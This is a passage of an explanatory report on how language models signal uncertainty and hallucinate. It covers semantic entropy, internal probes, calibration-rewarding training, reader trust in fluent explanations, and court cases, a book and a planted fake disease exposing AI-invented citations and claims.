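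Even a model whose stated confidence is informative may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on sets of science and mathematics questions. The models' confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, as they should, because a penalty doesn't change what a model knows. But the models did not abstain more often as the penalty rose. This may be why the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did so badly under large penalties. In such cases, a program that reads the stated confidence and applies the threshold could do better than a model instructed to apply it.

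### Agreement among repeated answers

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone showed that it didn't know. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, turns this into a number. The software puts the same question to the model several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" form one group. The entropy is then

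H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Three different birthdays give three groups of one third each, and H is ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. If two of them had agreed, H would be 0.64, and if all three had, it would be 0. Unlike token probability, the measure ignores differences in wording.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. If the training text contained a wrong heating value for coal coke, the model might answer 28.0 in every sample, and the entropy would be 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes semantic entropy as detecting only a subset of hallucinations, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur however one phrases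 the question, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that an equivalent wording corrects.

Post-training can also make answers more uniform without making them more accurate. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* notes that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain, so low entropy can be mistaken for certainty.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Generating ten answers takes ten runs of the model, and checking them against each other can require comparing 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes an estimator that performs as well with 41 percent fewer answers on average, but this still takes several times as much computation as answering once.

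For long answers, the software has to check each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) does this by generating 25 answers to the same prompt and recording whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In the biography tests, a score based on whether the other answers supported a claim had a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15. The score was better calibrated than the model's own stated confidence for four of the five models, all but GPT-4o.

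### Signals inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can interpret these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that respond almost only to names the model knows, and others that respond almost only to names it doesn't.

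These features affect what the model does. When the researchers artificially strengthened a "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent facts about him. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the feature directly. It suggests that some hallucinations begin when the model treats a name as familiar and then answers as if it had the facts. *HalluSAE* (2026) used the same kind of tool to find features associated with particular errors, including confusing one entity with another and shifting a number.

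A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It may have read a great deal about a scientist but never seen her date of birth. A "known" feature would presumably still be active, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the date the model gives is a guess.

Researchers can target correctness more directly with a probe, a small classifier they train on activations from answers or statements they have already labelled true or false. Damani and colleagues' probe is a real counterpart of model B. Its calibration error was only 0.10, so its confidence was about right on average, but its AUROC was 0.55, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

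### Checking facts without a search

Results from different tests are hard to compare, so it helps to run several methods on the same claims. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three small open models. Each method had to score a bare statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without the question or answer it came from, which ruled out methods based on repeated answers.

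The team's own method, INTRA, trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer in the middle third of the network, then combines the classifiers' scores. The training claims all came from one dataset, so most of the test shows how well the method transfers to new kinds of claim. The table gives average AUROC over the nine sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
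|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the statement | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Stated score | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Stated score with search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA matched the search-based method on Llama while using about a twentieth of the computing time. It did much worse than that method on the other two models, and on Phi-4-mini two older probes scored higher than INTRA, at about 0.73. One of those probes scored only 0.53 on Ministral. A probe that works on one model can be nearly worthless on another, so a developer would have to test it on each.

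GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 0.840 from memory alone, well above what the small models scored with search results. A check from memory is limited by what the checking model has stored, so using a larger model may help more than finding better ways to read a small model's activations.

The probability of the statement worked better for popular subjects and failed for the rarest, where a warning is most needed. Stated scores still worked for rare subjects, but in languages other than English the models refused or gave similar non-answers in up to 58 percent of cases.

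### Comparing answers with the training text

Whether a model should have said "I don't know" depends on what it could have learned from its training data. Outsiders can check this for Pythia, an open model whose training data is public. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched that data for the answers to trivia questions. Their software looked for documents containing both the answer and the names in the question, and a language model judged whether any of up to 100 of them contained the information needed to answer it. If none did, a second search examined the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. The paper counts a question as "answerable" if either search succeeds, and expects the model to say "I don't know" if both fail.

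Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues had earlier classed a question as unanswerable unless a model answered it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7 percent of the questions this rule rejects are answerable by their own standard, and they conclude that the rule treats inconsistent answers as a lack of knowledge. But 10,672 of the 11,266 questions in their whole test set are answerable by that standard, which is also 94.7 percent. The figure may therefore show mainly that the training text covers nearly all the trivia.

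Under this definition, a question can count as "answerable" even if the fact appeared once in Pythia's training data and the model never stored it, in which case "I don't know" would be the honest reply. The labels are also imperfect, since the judging model agreed with human annotators 82.8 percent of the time.

Pythia's token probabilities were almost the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. When the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know", it rarely did so on the unanswerable ones, and only 30 percent of the answers it gave matched an accepted answer. Training it to abstain raised this to about 39 percent at best. A system that searched the training text when asked a question, and abstained if it found nothing relevant, reached 63 percent. That system works because it doesn't rely on the model to judge its own knowledge. Pythia has 12 billion parameters and is far weaker than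 current commercial models, so they may not have the same problem.

### Obscure items and invented ones

Many tests of abstention use questions about things that don't exist, such as the Storyhouse bookshop. Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment alongside HalluHard to see whether models handle real but obscure things as well as invented ones. They wrote 350 short questions in five subjects. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real and invented items. One question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar that a local gallery has shown. Another is about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, but neither the work nor the artist exists. The real research papers had fewer than 50 citations.

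Models abstained more often on the invented items and did worse on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one has a faint one. The model then recognises the real item but lacks the detail, which they call a "dangerous middle zone". A guess about a real item also has some chance of being correct, which adds to the incentive to guess.

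This fits the experiment with the made-up athlete, in which a stronger sense of familiarity led to more invention. Readers are also most exposed to invented answers in this situation, because they seldom ask about things that don't exist but often ask about a minor artist, a local company or a little-cited paper. A model that correctly rejects a fictitious mountain may still invent the height of a real one, so someone who tests a chatbot with nonsense names will trust it too much.

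The invented names may also have been easier to reject because a title like *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* sounds made up, and a model could respond to the style instead of searching its memory. The experiment had 50 questions in each category, so it is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its exact size.

### Whether thinking makes a model more cautious

In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with thinking. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, had earlier found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining and lead to confident hallucinations.

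Fan and colleagues suspect that more effective thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. The split could also come from differences in what developers reward during training, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

More thinking also seems to make a model's stated confidence more accurate, up to a point. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

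Claude Fable 5.2 abstains about as often at the maximum effort setting as at the high one. Artificial Analysis' figures imply that it abstained or answered partially on about 10 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions at the high setting and 9 percent at the maximum. Both settings involve thinking, so these results don't show how often it would abstain without thinking.

A newer model may abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

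### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of building one threshold into a model with a fixed penalty, Damani and colleagues trained it to answer and state its confidence, with this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability. If the probability is 40 percent, the average reward is 0.16 for reporting it accurately and −0.2 for claiming certainty. A developer can then choose a confidence threshold to suit each product.

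If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model could score higher by giving answers it knows to be false. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0 percent confidence, would earn 0.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs to read, and tested it on six other datasets. These included SimpleQA and another trivia set, which test memory, as well as mathematics and science datasets.

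| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, the calibration error equalled the share of wrong answers in both columns, and AUROC was at chance level. Both results would be expected from a model that gives nearly 100 percent confidence for every answer. Adding the Brier term largely fixed this on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

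The improvement carried over only partly to the other tests. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and with an AUROC of 0.68, a wrong answer would get higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons. Newer work tries to give the model a better basis for its confidence estimate. *CALIBER* (2026) studies confidence stated before and after thinking. An estimate made beforehand can't draw on the reasoning, but it could help a system decide whether to search before it works on an answer. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) has the model rate its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer, and uses both ratings in training.

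## How confident and precise wording misleads readers

A model's internal confidence helps readers only if the answer conveys it. Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, so readers have to rely on the wording. An answer can sound certain and include exact figures or references even when the model's confidence is low. In experiments, people who judged answers by their wording could barely tell right ones from wrong ones, but they did respond when an answer began with "I am not sure".

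### How well readers judge an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For multiple choice, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, the team showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

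The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. Participants read the question and the explanation, but not the confidence figure, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. The team recruited 301 participants online, all native English speakers living in the United States.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the explanations the models wrote by default. The table gives the AUROC of each model's own confidence and of the participants' estimates, where 0.5 is chance level.

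| Model and questions | Participants | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 41 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 39 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 42 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, while the model's own confidence figure would be higher for the right one at least 75% of the time. Readers therefore did not get most of the information the models could have given about their own reliability.

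On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The team included many hard questions to get an even spread of model confidence, and the three models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to chatbots being right more often would give high ratings out of habit, but that habit wouldn't explain the low AUROC.

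People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their expertise above 50 percent had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and there was no evidence of a real difference.

Participants in the multiple-choice groups also answered each question themselves after reading the explanation. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Following the model was therefore sensible for people with no better information, even though they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

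The models in this study are long out of date, and current ones are right much more often. But the result is mainly about how people read explanations, which has probably changed less.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Another 179 participants saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

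Readers trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and bare statements least. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

Models can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. They also suggest that training on human preferences encourages such explanations, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. Their experiment did not test either idea.

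### When a model says it is not sure

Readers understood hedges well. They rated answers worded "I am not sure" lowest, those worded "I am somewhat sure" higher, and those worded "I am sure" highest. The evidence for each of these differences was very strong with all three models.

In this experiment, however, the models hedged on instruction, regardless of their actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than in the first experiment, and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were still less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so it doesn't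 show how people would respond to a chatbot that hedged honestly for months.

In the multiple-choice groups, hedges that matched the model's confidence improved participants' judgement but not the accuracy of their own answers, because they knew too little to improve on an answer they had reason to doubt. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity immediately after one runs into the other and sticks to it. When the prompt told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

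Even honest hedges are limited by how well the underlying signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, the measure based on agreement among repeated answers, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. If hedges followed that signal, a wrong answer would still sound surer than a right one in about a fifth of comparisons.

Adding web search does not by itself make a chatbot hedge. In a Columbia University test reported by Fortune (2025), researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Together the tools got more than 60 percent of the queries wrong, and they rarely used qualifying phrases. Error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. The test covered products from early 2025 and did not measure whether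 readers believed the answers.

### Exact figures and references

An exact figure may make an answer more convincing for a similar reason to length. A person who says "27 percent" rather than "about a quarter" has usually looked up the figure, but a model can produce either phrase equally easily. Steyvers and colleagues did not vary the precision of the answers, so their experiments can't show how much an exact figure adds to a reader's trust.

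In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude replied that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The paper, a 2018 study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, didn't examine memory and contained no such figure. Claude also got the year wrong. Illingworth writes that a number like this makes a sentence "feel checked", and that he noticed the error only because the paper was his. This is one anecdote, and the error may not be one of memory, since Claude may have been given the paper's text.

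References let readers check a claim, but many don't. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Those who do may find a real work that doesn't support the claim, as often happened in HalluHard. A survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer organisation Which? found that about half of those who use AI trust its answers, rising to about two thirds of frequent users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more.

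### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources and access to databases for doing so, yet they have repeatedly filed references that a chatbot made up. In the first widely publicised case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers on 22 June 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" ChatGPT couldn't yet search the web when the lawyers prepared the brief in early 2023, so the cases came from memory.

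One of them was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that there is a real but unrelated 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. The name, court and year of the invented case had the form of a genuine citation, which is easy for a model to imitate because legal texts contain so many.

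The invented case then briefly entered the reference works lawyers use to check cases. Judge Castel attached its text to his decision as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, imported the full text and turned its citations into links to other invented cases. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image.

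In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against similar mistakes. Willison (2025) called this hope naive in a post about the main record of such cases, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

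The list had 719 cases when Social Science Space (2026) discussed it in January. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a downloaded copy and counted 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

Many of the 2,184 entries do not involve a punished lawyer. In the United States, people representing themselves account for 885 entries and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and some of the others record no more than a warning. Among the 158 with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000. These amounts include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The largest is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court in that case found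 that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they had supported was a cover-up rather than a correction.

#### What judges punish

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, on 3 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ordered lawyers who had made such errors to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised in their motion to correct the errors. It said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and the opposing side, and explain where the error came from.

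A Delaware judge drew a similar distinction in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but none on the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. By contrast, a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they first tried to collect.

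Language models can also invent the facts of a case. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had used ChatGPT in an appeal against a murder conviction, because the chatbot had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Judges can look up a citation in any legal database, but they have to check testimony against the record of that trial.

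#### Whether the tools were searching

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says that people who filed invented material were most often using chatbots. But for most cases, the public record doesn't show which tool produced the invented material. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Westlaw. Knowing that a lawyer used ChatGPT still doesn't tell us whether the model searched the web before it answered.

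Some of the errors clearly involved more than a model's memory. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to an extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. In the US case *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using the legal AI tool CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk of such errors remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

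### What the court figures leave out

The rapid growth of Charlotin's list doesn't show that models have become less accurate. The number of cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share that contain invented material × share of those that a court notices and discusses

A rise in any of these factors makes the list longer. Use of AI is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain the growth in cases by itself, but it leaves out how often each person uses AI. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting invented citations. More use and better detection could raise the total even while models improve, as they have on tests such as AA-Omniscience.

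The list also can't show how likely a filing prepared with AI is to contain an invention, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Social Science Space points out that 719 cases is tiny compared with all the litigation in the United States, but that comparison may understate the risk, since most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI. UNC Law Library adds that the public sees only the cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

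An invented case is easy to catch, because a judge who looks it up finds nothing under that name, or a different case at the same page number. An invented quotation from a real case is harder to catch, and a false summary of a real decision is harder still, because someone has to read the decision. The list therefore probably undercounts these subtler errors.

Different compilers also get different totals. In early June 2026 Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

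Two British totals differ even more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by Lee (2026), a barrister, had reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases. At least one of the Bureau's cases was not an error of memory: a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

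Calculating an error rate requires a test with a known number of questions. In one such test, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those tools had legal documents to work from, so the figures don't estimate the error rate for answers from memory. They also don't show how many of the errors a lawyer would have caught before filing.

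In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Lexis and Westlaw now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases and try not to link the invented citations to anything. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited the invented *Varghese* case, in a decision that used it as a warning.

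### Invented quotations in a book about truth

Publishing has a different safeguard, fact-checkers, who can also miss a false quotation when it looks authentic. *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects people's idea of truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later The New York Times asked him about several suspicious quotations, and the next evening he confirmed that AI had invented or misattributed them. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude when working on the book.

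Some errors were harder to notice than others. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to quotations that didn't sound like them or misstated their views. A quotation from Meredith Broussard was real, but it came from a radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited. A quotation from Lee McIntyre contained several invented words, although he said it didn't misrepresent him. Someone who checked only whether McIntyre held that view would have approved the quotation.

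Rosenbaum said that he had marked in his notes which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested that this might not have been enough because fact-checkers usually assume that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word, so quotation marks can make a passage look less in need of checking. Wired, which published an excerpt from the book, said that its own fact-checkers had verified every quotation in it. Ordinary checking can therefore work, but only if someone traces each quotation to its source.

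The case doesn't show whether the chatbots were working from memory or from search results, since either can produce a false quotation. It also doesn't show how common such errors are in books. Many of the people quoted in this book were well-known writers who could recognise a false quotation, and a newspaper had taken an interest in the book. An invented remark attributed to someone dead or obscure would be less likely to be noticed.

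### A disease that researchers made up

In the court cases and the Rosenbaum book, tracing a reference or quotation to its source would have exposed the error. This check works less well when the false information comes from a real document. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden deliberately created such a case by inventing an eye disease called "bixonimania", in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them.

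The team first mentioned the disease in a blog post in March 2024, then posted two scholarly-looking papers about it on a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review. They included obvious clues for human readers. The disease's name had the psychiatric suffix "-mania", the lead author's university didn't exist, and the papers thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*.

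Chatbots nevertheless repeated the claim. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. By 2026 chatbots were suggesting the disease to people who had only described the symptoms. These users had even less reason to be suspicious than someone who asked about a strange name, because the chatbot presented the disease as a diagnosis.

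Under Bang and colleagues' definition, such an answer is false but not a hallucination if the planted papers were in the model's training data or search results. A user who asked for a source could have received a link to a real preprint. Only someone who read the paper closely or knew the field would have noticed the problem. Better calibration might not help, since a model could be confident of a false claim that its sources support.

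A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also cited one of the preprints about the invented disease, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Its authors may have found the preprint through a chatbot or an ordinary search, but neither they nor the reviewers seem to have noticed what the preprint contained. A false source can look more credible to later readers and models once a published paper cites it.

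After *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, several AI systems began giving correct answers. They may have found the news coverage through search, or the companies may have updated the models. The change therefore doesn't show whether the earlier answers came from memory or from a search that found the fake papers.

### Asking the same question every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started to test chatbots systematically instead of collecting errors that people happened to notice. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity asks leading models the same questions every day and scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and cites good sources.

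Full Fact published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They cover 22 questions over ten weeks, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the answers by hand. The results were mixed, though models answered many of the questions reliably and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive ones.

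Some of the failures would be hard to notice in a confidently worded answer. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, so a correct answer for someone in England could be wrong for someone in Scotland. These errors may not have come from memory, because a search can also return an old page or one about the wrong country.

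In a few cases, a model gave clearly inconsistent answers. A benchmark that repeats its questions can detect this, but a person who asks only once has no sign that the model might answer differently the next day. Asking again can expose such an error.

The choice of questions affects the results here too. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and the models made dozens of major errors. Several repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles correcting it.

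## Algorithms that remove a claim or make it less precise

A program can make a model's answer more reliable without looking anything up, by deleting doubtful claims or replacing them with vaguer ones. For example, it could change "born on 12 May 1931" to "born in 1931" or "born in the early 1930s", which are true whenever the exact date is right and may be true even when it is wrong. Both methods remove information from the answer, including some that is true.

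### Measuring what a vaguer answer loses

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score dates by how much they narrow down a period of 1,000 years:

credit = log(1000 / width) / log(1000 / width of one day)

The width is the length of time the answer covers, in years, so one day is 1/365. A correct exact date scores 1, a correct year scores 0.54, and "I don't know" scores 0. A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is.

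Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right if it gives the exact day of an event, 90 percent if it gives only the year, and 95 percent if it says "the early 1930s", meaning 1930 to 1933.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 May 1931" | 30% | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| "1931" | 90% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| "the early 1930s" | 95% | 0.43 | 0.36 |

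The year is the best answer here. If the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1, "the early 1930s" would score higher than the year, 0.26 to 0.19. The formula also weights precision the same way for every reader, though a historian may need only the decade and someone filling in an official form needs the day.

Many claims don't contain a date. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim about a person by how few people it fits:

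information = 1 − log(people the claim fits) / log(all people)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database that lists about 12.4 million people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, which gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39, and 135,340 were born in England, which gives "born in England" a score of 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second therefore keeps about 70 percent of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

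### Falling back to what the model can support

In December 2023, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for the economist Mark Bils: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three were wrong, but the year was right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a method called DRAG, which samples several answers and asks a model to state what they have in common, which for Bils would be "1958", or to say "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. When vaguer correct answers counted as right, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare subjects. Models therefore seem to know more about obscure people than their exact answers show.

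DRAG has to run the model several times for each question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to give the vaguer answer directly. They asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people, and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of the answers supported. They then trained the model to state that value, or to say "I don't know" if there wasn't one. The training target depends on agreement, not truth, so an error that the model makes consistently can become a target.

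The table shows the results for dates with three of the four models. Accuracy is a percentage and includes vaguer answers that are correct. The score is the one described above, multiplied by 100. "Year only" means that a program shortened every more precise date to the year.

| Model | Unchanged: accuracy | Score | Year only: accuracy | Score | Trained: accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
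| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4 | −23.8 | 74.5 | 15.0 | 69.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 | 20.0 | 84.0 | 29.3 | 70.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0 | −2.6 | 83.3 | 29.9 | 62.6 | 15.5 |

The crude rule of never giving a date more precisely than the year nearly doubled Ministral's accuracy, because many of its wrong dates fell in the right year. The marking probably exaggerates the gain a little, since a full date counted as wrong when the reference gave only a year. Ministral and Qwen scored better with training than with the rule, because after training they could still state some exact dates. For Gemma, the largest model, the rule worked better. That comparison slightly favours the rule, because Ellinger and Groh chose the year after seeing which level of precision scored best on the test.

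Gemma also had trouble with other kinds of questions, such as who wrote a book. Training raised its accuracy from 25 to 36 percent but made it attempt questions it had previously declined. An automatic comparison rated the untrained Gemma's answer higher on 1,103 questions, and on 916 of these the trained model gave a wrong answer where the untrained one had abstained. A developer who wants vaguer answers therefore has to check that the model still abstains when it should.

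A very vague answer can also do too well in such comparisons. Ellinger and Groh's rule ranks a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above an error. Under this rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends always reporting an answer's accuracy together with how much detail it keeps.

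#### Long answers

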